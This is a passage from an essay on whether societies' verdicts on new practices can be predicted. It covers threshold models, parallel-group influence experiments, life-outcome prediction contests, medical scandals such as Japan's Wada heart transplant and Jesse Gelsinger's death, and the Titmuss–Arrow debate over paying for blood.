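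The other 30 societies are less encouraging. All had a tipping point of 43 per cent, so a forecaster who looked only at gains and penalties would have predicted no change, but 16 of them changed. Andreoni and colleagues attribute this to people's growing belief that their own switch would speed up the change, but they inferred the size of that growth from what people did. The poll altered nobody's payoff and told members roughly what they could already have worked out, since everyone knew how preferences were shifting. It seems to have worked by letting people see that others were ready too. People in Tinghsien or Riyadh had much less information about each other's preferences.

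### What better measurements could add

A forecaster who could measure everyone's private views and thresholds would know when an apparent consensus lacked private support. A 2010–2011 survey cited by Bursztyn and colleagues found that 77 per cent of Saudi men supported women working outside the home. In 2016 the Saudi government planned to raise women's participation in the workforce from 22 per cent to 30 per cent by 2030, and the country passed that goal by 2021. A forecaster who trusted the private answers would have had good reason to think the target too low. But she could not have predicted the date from them, because the government also let women drive in 2018 and loosened the guardianship rules in 2019, and much of the growth may have come from such reforms.

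She could also tell a stable custom from a fragile one. A custom is fragile when many people's thresholds lie just above the current level of dissent, because a minor event could then start a rapid change. When few people's thresholds lie there, even a major scandal might change little. She wouldn't know which event would come or when, but a warning that a custom is fragile would still be useful for many purposes. Nobody in 1899 could have given such a warning about footbinding except by guessing.

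Thresholds are hard to measure even in principle because they aren't fixed. Kurzman (2004), in *Can Understanding Undermine Explanation?*, argues from the Iranian Revolution of 1979 that people in a revolution are mostly confused and act on their best guesses about what others will do. Those guesses can change suddenly in ways that neither participants nor observers can predict. Someone who honestly told a survey in 1977 that she would march if a tenth of the city marched might have found a year later that she needed half the city to join her, or only her brother. Kuran's forecaster can read preferences off people's foreheads, but if Kurzman is right, some of the information she needs doesn't exist yet.

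Who acts first also matters. Granovetter showed that counting friends more heavily than strangers can change the outcome, and people may react against those they dislike. *How out-group animosity can shape partisan divisions* (Nettasinghe, Percus and Lerman, 2025) models two parties whose members copy their own side and do the opposite of the other. When hostility outweighs loyalty, the parties can't reach a consensus, even if they start with identical opinions. It would then be a mistake to measure a single threshold per person, because ten more supporters from the other party could drive people away.

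When an option is new, people may have few private opinions to measure. Britons in 1780 had views about slavery, and Saudi husbands had views about their wives' jobs, whether or not they voiced them. But in 1977 most people had no settled private opinion of IVF. A forecaster could have measured how readily people followed one another, and so estimated how quickly a majority might form, but she would still have had to guess which opinion the first confident people would express.

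## How predictable are social outcomes when the data are rich?

When most people have no settled opinion, those who speak first may decide what the rest come to think. To find out how often this happens, researchers have put the same choices to many separate groups of similar people. Others have given hundreds of forecasters all the data they could gather about real families and tested how well the forecasters predicted what happened to those families next.

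### Groups that start alike

Music Lab was a website where people could listen to songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) used it to study 14,341 visitors, randomly assigning them to separate groups. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. Eight other groups also saw how often earlier visitors to their own group had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads.

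The researchers judged the appeal of each of the 48 songs by its popularity among people who saw no download counts. The best songs rarely did badly in the other groups and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere in the rankings. "Lockdown", by 52metro, ranked 26th in appeal, yet came first in one group and 40th in another. When the website listed songs in order of downloads, which made earlier choices more prominent, success became more unequal and harder to predict. Salganik and Watts (2009) got similar results from a different pool of participants.

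False popularity could also become real. *Leading the Herd Astray* describes an experiment with 12,207 people in which researchers reversed songs' true download counts so that unpopular songs looked like hits. Most songs then kept their false gain or loss in popularity, but the very best ones recovered in the long run.

People don't have to justify their music downloads to their neighbours, so these results may not carry over to moral issues. In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) came closer by asking Americans about issues that might become controversial, including robot lawyers, genetic information and a ban on cryptocurrencies. They chose issues on which people had few opinions and the parties had no clear positions. Two experiments involved 4,581 people, half Democrats and half Republicans. Each experiment had ten groups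 and 20 statements. In eight groups, a statement appeared in blue if Democrats in that group had so far been more likely to agree with it, and in red if Republicans had. The two control groups answered without this information.

In the first experiment, the parties did not clearly disagree on any statement in the control groups. In the other eight groups, the average gap between them was two to three times as large. On 13 of the 20 statements, the party more likely to agree in one group was more likely to disagree in another. For example, most Democrats in one group supported a statement about students' character and most Republicans opposed it, while the reverse was true in four other groups. When Macy and colleagues compared the groups two at a time, the party more likely to agree differed in 49 per cent of comparisons, about what chance would produce.

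Issues that went together in one of these groups often didn't in another. How strongly two issues were linked in one group explained only 3 per cent of the variation in such links in the other groups. Yet anyone who saw only one group might have attributed its divisions to the parties' deeper values.

The first ten people to answer had a large effect. The gap between the parties among those ten had a correlation of 0.67 with the gap among everyone who answered later. The paper gives the correlation between that later gap and the gap in the control groups as 0.18 in one place and 0.43 in another. Since 0.18 is about the square of 0.43, the lower figure may be a share of variance. If so, the early answers mattered less, relative to people's own leanings, than the paper suggests.

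In the second experiment, people competed for a $100 prize by predicting which party would be more likely to agree with each statement. They first picked an explanation for their party's position, and gave their own opinion last. Macy and colleagues expected the prize to make people pay more attention to earlier answers, but 38 per cent of predictions went against those answers. This time the control groups predicted the outcome better than the first ten people did, with a correlation of 0.69 compared with 0.42. Having to explain a position probably made people think more about the statement itself. If so, a society's values may predict its verdict less well when people copy each other than when they discuss reasons.

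### Party positions and total support

Macy's result is about which party takes which side, but a verdict in public opinion depends on how many people agree in total. Suppose two groups each have equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. In one group, 65 per cent of Democrats and 40 per cent of Republicans support a new option, and in the other the figures are reversed. The parties have swapped sides, yet total support is 52.5 per cent in both groups.

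The paper doesn't report total support for each group, so the closest figures are for majorities within each party. In 40 per cent of comparisons between two groups, one party's majority took a different side in each group, and in 20 per cent both parties' majorities did. If both parties moved from approval to rejection, the overall verdict changed, but if they swapped positions, it may not have.

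The gap between the parties differed by 28 percentage points, on average, from one group to another. If support among Democrats and Republicans had varied independently and by similar amounts, total support would have differed by roughly half as much, or 14 points. If one party's support had risen whenever the other's fell, total support would have differed less, and perhaps hardly at all. The experiment probably pushed the parties in opposite directions, because participants learned which party was more supportive, not how many people agreed overall. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a society's overall opinion of a new option isn't settled in advance.

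The result may matter more for law. If chance early on determines which party opposes an option, whether it becomes illegal could depend on which party wins the next election.

### When an early majority lasts

The Music Lab groups might have become more alike if the experiment had run longer. The sociologist Arnout van de Rijt later reanalysed the data and found that the groups were slowly converging on what people chose without social influence. Macy and colleagues found no such convergence in their own experiments, though each group had only about 230 people.

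Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The marginal majority effect*, offer an explanation for why some early majorities last and others don't. In a hypothetical example, people decide one after another whether to approve or reject a new option. When the two sides are level, the next person has a 55 per cent chance of approving and a 45 per cent chance of rejecting. The gap in inherent appeal, $d$, is therefore 0.10. People also lean towards whichever side is ahead, however narrowly. When rejection goes from just behind to just ahead, the chance that the next person rejects the option jumps by $M$, the *marginal majority effect*.

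If $M$ is 0.20, the next person rejects the option with a probability of 35 per cent when rejection is behind and 55 per cent when it is ahead. If rejection gets ahead early by chance, most newcomers will choose it and it can stay ahead. If approval is more appealing, so that $d$ is 0.30, the probabilities fall to 25 and 45 per cent. Even when rejection is ahead, fewer than half the newcomers choose it, so its lead eventually disappears.

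Gelastopoulos and colleagues use *lock-in* to mean a lasting majority for the less appealing side. They prove that lock-in is possible whenever $M > d$, and that its probability is then at least

$$\frac{2(M-d)(1-d)}{(1-d)(1-d+M)+2M}.$$

When $M$ is 0.20 and $d$ is 0.10, this minimum is about 13 per cent. The resulting majority can last even if it is small. In standard models, where influence grows gradually with the size of the majority, the less appealing side can't keep a narrow lead.

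The researchers checked the condition against three experiments, including Macy's. The less appealing side finished ahead in at least one group on 28 of the 29 questions where $M$ was larger than $d$, and on only five of 26 questions where it wasn't. But where lock-in was possible, the less appealing side won only 103 of 280 runs. The main analysis used the same data to estimate $M$ and $d$ and to look for lock-in, so it is better evidence that the condition explains past results than that it predicts new ones. When the researchers used separate data for each step, they found only moderate support for the condition.

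In one of the three experiments, van de Rijt asked seven questions, mostly about taste, such as which of two artworks people preferred. He gave the less attractive answer a false lead of about 110 to 10 in groups of 3,500 people, and it never kept its majority. Macy's experiments produced lock-in far more often. On 19 of the 20 issues, the party less inclined to agree in the control groups finished ahead in at least one other group. (The reanalysis counts even tiny leads, which is probably why this figure is higher than Macy's 13.) The issues were unfamiliar, so $d$ was small. Participants also saw only which party was ahead, so a tiny lead had as much influence as a huge one. News reports that name the leader in a poll without giving the numbers may have a similar effect.

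On this account, present values determine the verdict if they favour one side strongly enough to outweigh people's tendency to follow a majority. Among Americans who gave Gallup an opinion on IVF in August 1978, the gap in favour was about 0.36, much larger than the jump on any of van de Rijt's seven questions. If these answers reflected people's own leanings, an early majority against IVF would probably not have lasted. But Gallup's respondents had already heard about a healthy baby and other people's reactions to her, so nobody knows what the gap would have been otherwise.

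### Predicting what happens to families

Experiments with parallel groups show how chance can affect outcomes when researchers control what people see. Outside the laboratory, researchers can test how well the best available data predict real outcomes. The Fragile Families and Child Wellbeing Study, as it was then named, followed thousands of American children born around 2000. Its interviewers questioned parents, teachers and children, visited homes and tested the children's vocabulary. By the time the children were nine, the study had data on 4,242 families, with up to 12,942 variables for each.

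*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest in which 160 teams of researchers used these data to predict six outcomes at age 15. The teams received the outcomes for half of the families and predicted them for the rest. The organisers scored the predictions by $R^2$, which is 0 for a forecast that assigns every family the average and 1 for a perfect forecast.

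The best $R^2$ was 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for the child's school grades, and between 0.03 and 0.06 for the other four outcomes: the child's perseverance, eviction, a parent's or other carer's job loss, and that carer's job training. Even at 0.23, the typical error is only about 12 per cent smaller than it would be from predicting the average for everyone. A simple model did almost as well, and beat many of the teams, using only the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it.

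Teams that used very different methods made predictions that were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and they tended to be wrong about the same families. A poor choice of method therefore doesn't seem to explain the results.

To find out why, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, choosing many whose children had much higher or lower grades than the best model predicted. Some grades depended on events after the last survey. One girl's father died, her mother became depressed and the girl eventually left school. A boy called Charles moved his online schooling to the basement and played video games there during the term the survey asked about. The model had predicted a grade average of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4, but he reported 1.75. His grades recovered when his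 mother made him work upstairs again.

Other errors arose because the survey had missed or simplified something. Lola did better than expected, perhaps because an elderly neighbour got her ready for school and her grandparents helped her enrol in a better one. Hennessey answered that she was "not very close" to her mother, the worst answer available, but they physically fought and her mother sometimes threw her out.

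Lundberg and colleagues divide the expected squared error into two parts:

$$E\big[(Y-\hat f(X))^2\big] = E\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid X)\big] + E\big[(\hat f(X)-E[Y\mid X])^2\big]$$

Here $Y$ is the outcome, $X$ the data about a person and $\hat f(X)$ the prediction. The first term on the right is *irreducible error*, which arises because people who look identical in the data have different outcomes. The second is *learning error*, the distance between the prediction and the true average outcome for people with the same data. More cases or a better model can reduce learning error, but researchers need to measure different things to reduce irreducible error.

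However, measuring more variables can make the model harder to learn. Even if each of the 12,942 variables had only two possible values, there would be $2^{12{,}942}$ possible kinds of family, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. A forecaster can't see enough examples of each kind to learn its average outcome.

### A later challenge about births

The Fragile Families Challenge couldn't show how much of the remaining error came from chance. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports an attempt to estimate this through a Dutch contest called PreFer. In the contest, 147 researchers used data up to 2020 to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child in the next three years. Some teams used government records covering about six million people, and others used a survey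 that asked about health, relationships and plans.

The contest scored models by F1, which equals 1 only if a model identifies everyone who has a child and no one else. The best model using government records scored 0.59, and the best using the survey scored 0.76. The survey model was rarely wrong when it predicted a birth, but it missed a third of the people who had a child. Its main advantage was that respondents had said whether and when they wanted children. A model using only those answers scored 0.64. Forecasters of a society's verdict have no equivalent data, because they can't ask a society what it intends to conclude.

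Even perfect knowledge of people's plans would not have made births fully predictable. Couples who start trying on the same day conceive in different months, some pregnancies end in miscarriage, and contraception fails. Sivak and colleagues simulated these chance events and estimated that the best possible F1 was between 0.86 and 0.94 for the survey, and slightly higher for the government records. The actual forecasts scored well below that. The gap could come from missing data, weak methods or chance events that the simulation left out, such as when people meet a partner.

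More of the same data probably wouldn't have helped much. The model based on government records improved little when trained on data from more than about 100,000 people. One team adapted a language model to the task, and it did no better than older methods, though the contest was in 2024 and newer systems might do better.

### Forecasting societies instead of people

These contests were about individuals, but *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists’ forecasts of societal change* (Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues, 2023) tested forecasts about whole societies. Social scientists received past data on topics such as political polarisation, ideological preferences, life satisfaction and racial bias, and made monthly forecasts for the next year. In the first of two tournaments, 86 teams made 359 forecasts.

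On average, the social scientists were no more accurate than simple statistical rules, such as predicting the historical average or extending a straight line. They also did no better than the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public. Teams were more accurate if they had expertise in the topic, combined several disciplines, relied on past data and kept their models simple. In *Mega project raises questions about psychological scientists accuracy in predicting societal change* (2023), a researcher told PsyPost that a parallel study of psychologists' predictions had also been disappointing, though the psychologists were more aware of how uncertain such predictions are.

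Societal averages resemble verdicts more than school grades do, but many of them change little in a year, so it is hard to forecast them more accurately than a simple rule does. The tournaments also didn't include forecasts of how people would judge something new. In them, expertise in social science didn't, on average, improve short-term forecasts.

### When individual errors cancel

Even if nobody can predict one child's grades, it may still be possible to predict the moral opinions of a whole country. Lundberg and colleagues point out that researchers can estimate a group's average well even when its members' outcomes vary widely. In the Dutch records, about 15 per cent of people had a child within three years. If each person's chance of having a child were known and unrelated to other people's, a forecaster could predict the number who did, roughly 880,000, to within a thousand or two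 without knowing which people they would be.

The errors cancel because they are independent. If events push everyone in the same direction, they don't. Suppose that each of $n$ people has a chance $p$ of approving of a new option, and imagine rerunning history many times. If any two people's opinions have a correlation of $\rho$ across these reruns, the share who approve typically varies by

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{n-1}{n}\rho\right)}.$$

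Suppose each of a million people has a 60 per cent chance of approving a new option. If their opinions are independent, the share who approve varies by only about 0.05 percentage points between reruns. A correlation of 0.01 between any two people's opinions raises this to about 5 points, and a larger population hardly reduces it. If the correlation is 0.1, the share varies by about 15 points, and a majority would reject the option in roughly a quarter of reruns. In a Pólya urn that starts with one ball of each of two colours, the correlation between any two draws is one third, which is why the final share of each colour is so hard to predict.

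People's opinions become correlated if they copy one another or react to the same news. A survey of one society can't measure this correlation, however large the sample, because everyone in it has lived through the same history. Experiments with parallel groups can measure it, at least for the issues and kinds of influence they include. They also show that influence doesn't always leave lasting differences. In van de Rijt's experiment, later participants' choices outweighed a large false lead.

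Combining the 160 teams' predictions in the Fragile Families Challenge barely improved accuracy, because the teams had made similar mistakes.

Legal verdicts can also depend on very few people. If each judge on a court of nine independently has a 60 per cent chance of voting to permit an option, the court will ban it about 27 per cent of the time. A majority of a million independent voters with the same chance would practically never reject it. Predicting a court's verdict therefore depends partly on predicting how individual judges will vote.

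### What better data could change

A more capable forecaster could probably reduce some of the errors in the Fragile Families Challenge, but the contest doesn't show how many. It measured how well 160 teams did with one set of data, and their errors combined chance, missing information and imperfect models. Lundberg and colleagues separate learning error from the rest in theory but don't estimate the size of each part. Even the error they call irreducible includes much that somebody could have found out. Another survey question might have revealed Lola's helpful neighbour or how bad Hennessey's relationship with her mother was. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) makes a related argument against a fixed division between reducible and irreducible error, because researchers are rapidly eliminating some kinds of error that are truly reducible.

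PreFer comes closest to measuring a limit that no forecaster could overcome, but Sivak and colleagues warn that some of what they treat as chance may be ignorance. Genes and the environment affect how easily people conceive, so a better understanding of biology could raise the limit somewhat. The team expects most of the limit to remain in practice, because forecasters would need data about individual cells and monthly cycles that nobody is likely to collect. The social scientists' tournaments measured only the participants' skill, and better methods might improve on it.

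In the experiments with parallel groups, by contrast, a forecaster could not have predicted which group would reach which result from people's values alone, however much data she had and however good her model was. She might have predicted the results if she had also known who would answer first and what they would say.

A forecaster could also have waited for the first answers before making a prediction. In Macy's first experiment, the first ten answers out of roughly 230 were a fairly good guide to the party divisions that followed. Someone forecasting a real verdict might likewise learn a lot soon after an option arrives. But Macy's participants answered one at a time, so it was obvious who came first. In a country, millions of people react at once, and the forecaster would have to work out whose reactions the others will notice.

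## Can one scandal decide how a medical option is judged?

Errors in predictions about individuals stop cancelling out when an event pushes everyone in the same direction, and a medical scandal can do that within days. The political scientist John Kingdon introduced the term *focusing event* in 1984 for a crisis that makes people in government notice a problem. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) adopts a narrower definition that Thomas Birkland gave in 1997. Under this definition, a focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, harms or threatens a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time.

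Birkland speaks of *potential* focusing events, because nobody can know beforehand how much effect one will have. Most disasters bring bad publicity but little action, and school shootings in the United States seldom lead to new laws. According to DeLeo and colleagues, single events rarely create an opening for reform, and such openings more often come after repeated experience of a problem. There are exceptions, such as the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, which ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

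Publicity makes people form opinions on matters they had ignored and gives them a vivid example to reason from. Birkland (2018) discusses the idea that events also give advocates more effective rhetoric, though he thinks it needs careful scrutiny. Groups that already have a written proposal benefit most, because the chance to act usually passes when news coverage fades.

A scandal may affect only the *timing* of a verdict, hastening or delaying one that lasting arguments would have produced anyway. Or, if it comes at the right moment, it may *entrench* a verdict by leading to laws and institutions that keep it in place long after most people have forgotten the scandal. If scandals affect only timing, a society that had one should eventually reach the same verdict as similar societies that didn't.

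### Japan's first heart transplant

Japanese surgeons began transplanting kidneys in 1956 and livers in 1964, about as early as surgeons elsewhere. The country's first heart transplant, in August 1968, came eight months after the world's first, according to *A Cooperative Environment for Ventricular Assist Device Development and Application* (Karigyo, Fonseca and colleagues, 2022). Juro Wada, a surgeon in Sapporo, transplanted a drowned student's heart into an 18-year-old, who lived for 83 days. Critics then asked whether the donor had really been brain-dead and whether the patient had needed a new heart. Some people considered it murder to remove the donor's heart, according to *Public appraisal of government efforts and participation intent in medico-ethical policymaking*. Wada faced a criminal investigation but was never convicted.

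Japanese surgeons did not transplant another heart until 1999. No law forbade heart transplants, but because the law did not recognise brain death, a surgeon who removed a beating heart risked a murder complaint. Doctors at the University of Tsukuba faced such a complaint in 1985 after taking organs from a brain-dead woman in 1984.

The Japanese parliament finally passed a strict law in 1997. Brain death counted as death only for organ donation, and donors had to be at least 15, to have consented in writing and to have their family's agreement (*Current status of pediatric transplantation in Japan*). Over the next 13 years Japan had 86 brain-dead donors, according to *The History of Clinical Islet Transplantation in Japan*. Parliament revised the law in 2009. Since July 2010, families have been able to consent when the dead person's wishes are unknown, and children under 15 have been able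 to be donors. The number of heart transplants has risen, but Kotani (2025), in *Barriers and solutions for introducing donation after circulatory death (DCD) in Japan*, reports only 115 in 2023, with 861 people waiting the following January. American surgeons transplant more than 4,000 hearts a year.

This history seems to fit the entrenchment reading, but the scandal can't explain the whole delay. Most hospitals elsewhere also stopped transplanting hearts until about 1980, so Japan was unusual only in the two decades after that. A rival explanation is Japanese antipathy to brain death, which *Conscience in health care and the definitions of death* says people often blamed for the slow progress of the law. If that antipathy was older than the Wada case, a more careful surgeon might have faced it too. *Cultural sensitivity in brain death determination* gives weight to both causes, citing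 Confucian ideas about the family and the publicity about Wada.

An American case from the same year suggests that an early scandal isn't enough by itself to decide how a medical option is judged. In May 1968 surgeons in Richmond, Virginia, removed the heart of Bruce Tucker, a Black labourer with a severe head injury, without his family's consent. His brother sued, but in 1972 a jury sided with the surgeons, and American states went on to recognise brain death. The comparison is imperfect, because Tucker's case got much less national attention than Wada's.

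Without the Wada case, Japan would probably have had a law sooner, and perhaps a less restrictive one. The number of donors rose after 2010, which suggests that the terms of the 1997 law had kept it down. But those terms were a compromise with opponents of brain death, and nobody can know how many opponents there would have been if Wada had never operated.

### Jesse Gelsinger and gene therapy

American doctors began the first approved trial of gene therapy in 1990. By 1999 about 4,000 patients had taken part in such trials, and few had clearly benefited. Polls in 1986 and 1992 had found that large majorities of Americans approved of using gene therapy against serious disease.

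Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of an inherited liver disorder, which he controlled with drugs and diet. In September 1999 researchers at the University of Pennsylvania injected him with a modified cold virus carrying a working copy of the gene he needed. They were testing the safety of a treatment meant for babies with a fatal form of the disorder. He died four days after the injection. Investigators found that his ammonia level had been too high for him to take part, and that his consent form hadn't mentioned monkeys that died after similar injections. James Wilson, who headed the research institute, had founded a company with a stake in the work.

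The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stopped the university's gene therapy trials, and federal agencies tightened their monitoring of others. From 2002, several children in Paris developed leukaemia after gene therapy had apparently cured their immune deficiency, and the FDA suspended about 30 American trials. But research continued, and many researchers switched to safer viruses, including some that Wilson's laboratory had discovered. European regulators approved a gene therapy for an inherited disease in 2012, and the FDA approved one in 2017.

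The timing reading fits this case well, though even the delay may have had more to do with the poor viruses used to deliver genes than with the scandal. The objections were mostly about safety, so better technology could address them. Later deaths didn't reverse the verdict. After two boys treated for muscular dystrophy died of liver failure in 2025, regulators restricted the therapy they had received but left other gene therapies on the market. Gene therapy won acceptance despite Gelsinger's death and several others, so it would almost certainly have been accepted if he had lived.

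### Thalidomide and Sherri Finkbine

In the early 1960s most American states allowed abortion only to save the woman's life. But in 1959 the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers that drafts model laws, had proposed also allowing it in cases of rape, grave fetal defects and serious risks to the woman's health. Reformers therefore had a draft law ready when an event drew public attention to the issue.

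In 1962, Sherri Finkbine, who presented a children's television programme in Phoenix, was expecting her fifth child. She had taken pills her husband brought back from Europe, then learned they contained thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies. A hospital agreed to perform an abortion. She told a newspaper about the drug to warn other women, and the hospital cancelled the abortion after the story appeared. She had it in Sweden, where the doctor told her the fetus was badly deformed.

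Gallup found that 52 per cent of Americans thought she had done the right thing and 32 per cent thought she had done wrong. No earlier poll had asked a comparable question, so nobody knows how much her case changed opinion. In national surveys, support for legal abortion in cases of serious fetal defect rose from about 55 per cent in 1965 to about 75 per cent in 1972, and it stayed near that level for decades. Colorado adopted a version of the Institute's proposal in 1967. The law proved less stable than opinion on this ground for abortion, since the Supreme Court legalised abortion nationwide in 1973 but returned the question to the states in 2022.

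The shift in opinion would probably have happened without Finkbine. A rubella epidemic reached the United States in 1964 and left about 20,000 babies with birth defects. The historian Leslie Reagan gives it a major role in her account of abortion reform, *Dangerous Pregnancies* (2010). Thousands of pregnant women faced much the same choice as Finkbine, and one of them could easily have become famous instead.

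Thalidomide had a more lasting effect on drug regulation. Before the scandal, Senator Estes Kefauver had been struggling to pass a strong drug bill. In October 1962, Congress unanimously required companies to prove that a drug worked before they could sell it, and that requirement still stands. Without thalidomide, Congress might have settled for a much weaker law, which drug companies might have managed to preserve for decades. The scandal therefore seems to have affected when society reached its verdict on abortion, but to have entrenched a stricter standard for drug approval that might not otherwise have been adopted.

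### The American organ-procurement investigations

In the United States, nonprofit organ procurement organisations arrange the recovery of organs from people who have died. Donations from the dead rose for 14 years in a row through 2024. Much of the growth came from patients who were not brain-dead but died after doctors withdrew life support. Their number rose from 118 in 2000 to 8,129 in 2025, according to HealthDay (2026).

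On 21 July 2025 HHS, the US health department, published an investigation of the organ procurement organisation serving Kentucky. Investigators examined 351 cases in which a donation was authorised but never took place. They found concerning features in 103, and at least 28 patients might not have been dead when the procurement process began. Newspapers reported similar cases elsewhere, and many people took their names off donor registries. More than 4,200 did so in Texas in a single week, according to the Center for Health Journalism's *Here’s who suffers most when thousands opt out of organ donor lists*.

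The number of deceased kidney donors fell by about 4 per cent, from 15,937 in 2024 to 15,274 in 2025. Axios' *Kidney donations dip amid transplant scrutiny* (2026) dates the start of the decline to June, when the Senate released its own investigation. Total transplants still rose, from 48,150 to just over 49,000, according to the Associated Press' *Public mistrust linked to drop in deceased donor organ donations*.

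People leaving the registries can't account for much of the fall. AOPO (2026), the procurement organisations' trade group, says that tens of thousands left in 2025, but more than 170 million Americans are registered. Only about three in 1,000 people die in circumstances that allow donation, according to Colorado Public Radio's *As national numbers dip, Colorado’s organ donors stay steady* (2026). If 50,000 people had left and 1 per cent of them had died within a year, there would have been one or two fewer donors, while the actual fall was 663. More families may have refused, and the Kidney Transplant Collaborative (2026), which campaigns for living donation, suggests that procurement organisations became more cautious. Fewer Americans were also dying of drug overdoses, which had been an important source of donors.

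The loss of trust began before 2025. The share of Americans who sign up as donors when they get a driving licence fell from 50.3 per cent in 2021 to 44.1 per cent in 2024, according to Denver7's *New organ donation rules create standardized nationwide process*.

The campaign to reform the system also began before the scandal. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to save thousands of lives & billions of dollars* (2026) describes a federal rule, completed in 2020 and 2021, that would end the contracts of procurement organisations with poor results. After the scandal, HHS moved to close the Miami organisation in September 2025 and the Kentucky one in August 2026.

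That same August, the board of the national transplant network approved new rules for donation after circulatory death. Anyone involved can now have a donation paused, and surgeons must wait at least five minutes after the declaration of death. But NPR's *Are you an organ donor?* (2026) reports that the rules also let donation staff approach families before the families have decided to end treatment. Critics fear this will pressure families. Procurement organisations supported the change, which the network expects to increase donations. The scandal was about organisations moving too fast, so even someone who foresaw it might not have predicted reforms that also let them start earlier.

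It is too soon to know what lasting effect the investigations will have. Americans will very probably go on accepting organ donation, as they would have anyway. The new rules are more likely to have a lasting effect, because hospitals will build their routines around them.

### Why the moment matters

Of the four medical options, brain-dead donation in Japan is the most likely to have turned out differently without its scandal. When Wada operated, Japan had no law on brain death and no living heart recipients to speak up for the operation. By contrast, gene therapy already had public support and a system of oversight when Gelsinger died. By 2025, American surgeons were performing more than 100 transplants a day, so many patients, families and hospitals had reason to defend donation.

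Four well-remembered cases can't show how often scandals entrench a verdict, just as remembered cases of repugnance can't give a base rate. Even a complete list of early accidents would be hard to interpret, because accidents aren't random. Careless surgeons and weak oversight cause scandals, and they may also give people good reason to reject a procedure even if no scandal occurs.

### Predicting that a scandal will come

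A forecaster may be confident that some scandal will come without knowing which one or when. If scandals strike at random with an average of $\lambda$ per year, the chance of at least one within $t$ years is

$$1-e^{-\lambda t}.$$

With one scandal every five years on average, $\lambda$ is 0.2. The chance of at least one within ten years is 86 per cent, but the chance of one within the first two years is only 33 per cent. On the timing reading, it hardly matters when the scandal comes, because the verdict will be the same. The timing matters a great deal if early scandals can entrench a ban. If half of the scandals in the first two years entrenched one, and later scandals never did, the forecaster would put the chance of a ban at about one in six, and she could not find out which way it would go by studying people's values.

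She could refine the rate by studying the technology. The number of American donors after circulatory death grew about 69-fold between 2000 and 2025, so if the risk of a serious mistake per donor had stayed the same, the number of mistakes would have grown 69-fold too. There were also warnings before Gelsinger died. Researchers using the same kind of virus had promptly reported only 39 of 691 serious adverse events to the National Institutes of Health, so a dangerous pattern could easily have gone unnoticed.

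A scandal can break years after the mistake that caused it, however. In the best-known Kentucky case, in 2021, staff pressed on with plans to take organs from a man who was waking from an overdose. A committee of the transplant network closed the case without action. It became national news only in 2024, and the federal findings came out in 2025. To predict those dates, a forecaster would have had to foresee what whistleblowers, reporters and members of Congress would do.

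Practices vulnerable to scandal are easier to identify. One is normothermic regional perfusion, in which doctors declare a donor dead and then use a pump to restart blood flow to the organs. Surgeons block the vessels to the head, but a transplant surgeon told WUWM in *A new policy could help solve the U.S. organ shortage* (2026) that her colleagues had seen signs of life when blood reached the brain. In November 2026 the network's board approved its first national policy on the procedure, under which surgeons are to cut the vessels open as well as clamp them. Critics say this does little to improve safety and doesn't answer their objection that restarting circulation undoes the basis for declaring the donor dead.

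A medical practice can remain vulnerable to the same concern for decades. In 1968, Japanese critics worried about a conflict of interest between caring for a dying patient and obtaining a heart. In 2026, the American bioethicist Lainie Ross told NPR that families need to know a doctor isn't giving up on a patient for the sake of the organs. Someone who had studied the Wada case could have warned American hospitals about this danger long before 2025, but could not have predicted when it would make the news.

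## Why is blood or an organ a gift in one place and paid for in another?

Britain's health service accepts blood, plasma and kidneys only as gifts. Americans also give whole blood without payment, but companies pay them for plasma, the liquid part of blood. Iran pays people who give a kidney to a stranger, while the United States can imprison someone for up to five years for buying or selling one. If an early law or scandal can entrench a verdict, these rules might differ because of who acted first, even between places with similar values.

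### Titmuss and Arrow on paying for blood

The British social scientist Richard Titmuss compared the English and American blood supplies of the late 1960s in *The Gift Relationship* (1970). England relied on unpaid volunteers. Titmuss estimated that about a third of American blood came from paid donors and less than a tenth from ordinary volunteers. Most of the rest came from people who owed blood for a transfusion or wanted credit against a future one. Hepatitis was a chronic problem in American blood and almost absent from English blood, as the sociologist Kieran Healy (2006) recounts in *Last Best Gifts*.

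Titmuss argued that paying for blood makes the supply worse, because the people most likely to sell it are also the most likely to be ill, and those who need the money have a reason to hide an illness that would disqualify them. He thought payment also drove volunteers away, which worsened the supply further. His most important claim was the moral one that giving blood to strangers strengthens a community and a market in blood weakens it.

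The economist Kenneth Arrow replied to Titmuss in *Gifts and Exchanges* (1972). According to Dissent's *The Blood Debate and Altruism*, he and other reviewers praised Titmuss for exposing the waste and disease in the American system. But Arrow couldn't see what payment had to do with waste, or why a market should reduce giving, since letting some people sell blood doesn't stop others from donating it. Singer answered in *Altruism and Commerce* that Titmuss had explained the waste: blood spoils, so an efficient service needs a regular supply. Singer also thought a market did take something from donors, because a gift that is beyond price when nobody can buy blood becomes the equivalent of $50 when a pint costs $50.

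Later research supports both sides. In a Swedish experiment that Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson published in 2008, an offer of about seven dollars cut the share of women willing to become blood donors from 52 to 30 per cent. The offer had no clear effect on men, and the drop among women disappeared when they could give the money to charity. But Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim reviewed field studies in 2013 and found that nearly all the rewards brought in more blood and few made it less safe. Whether Titmuss was right about the facts seems to depend on the reward, the donors and whether laboratories can detect health problems that sellers hide.

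### How Britain and the United States organised their supplies

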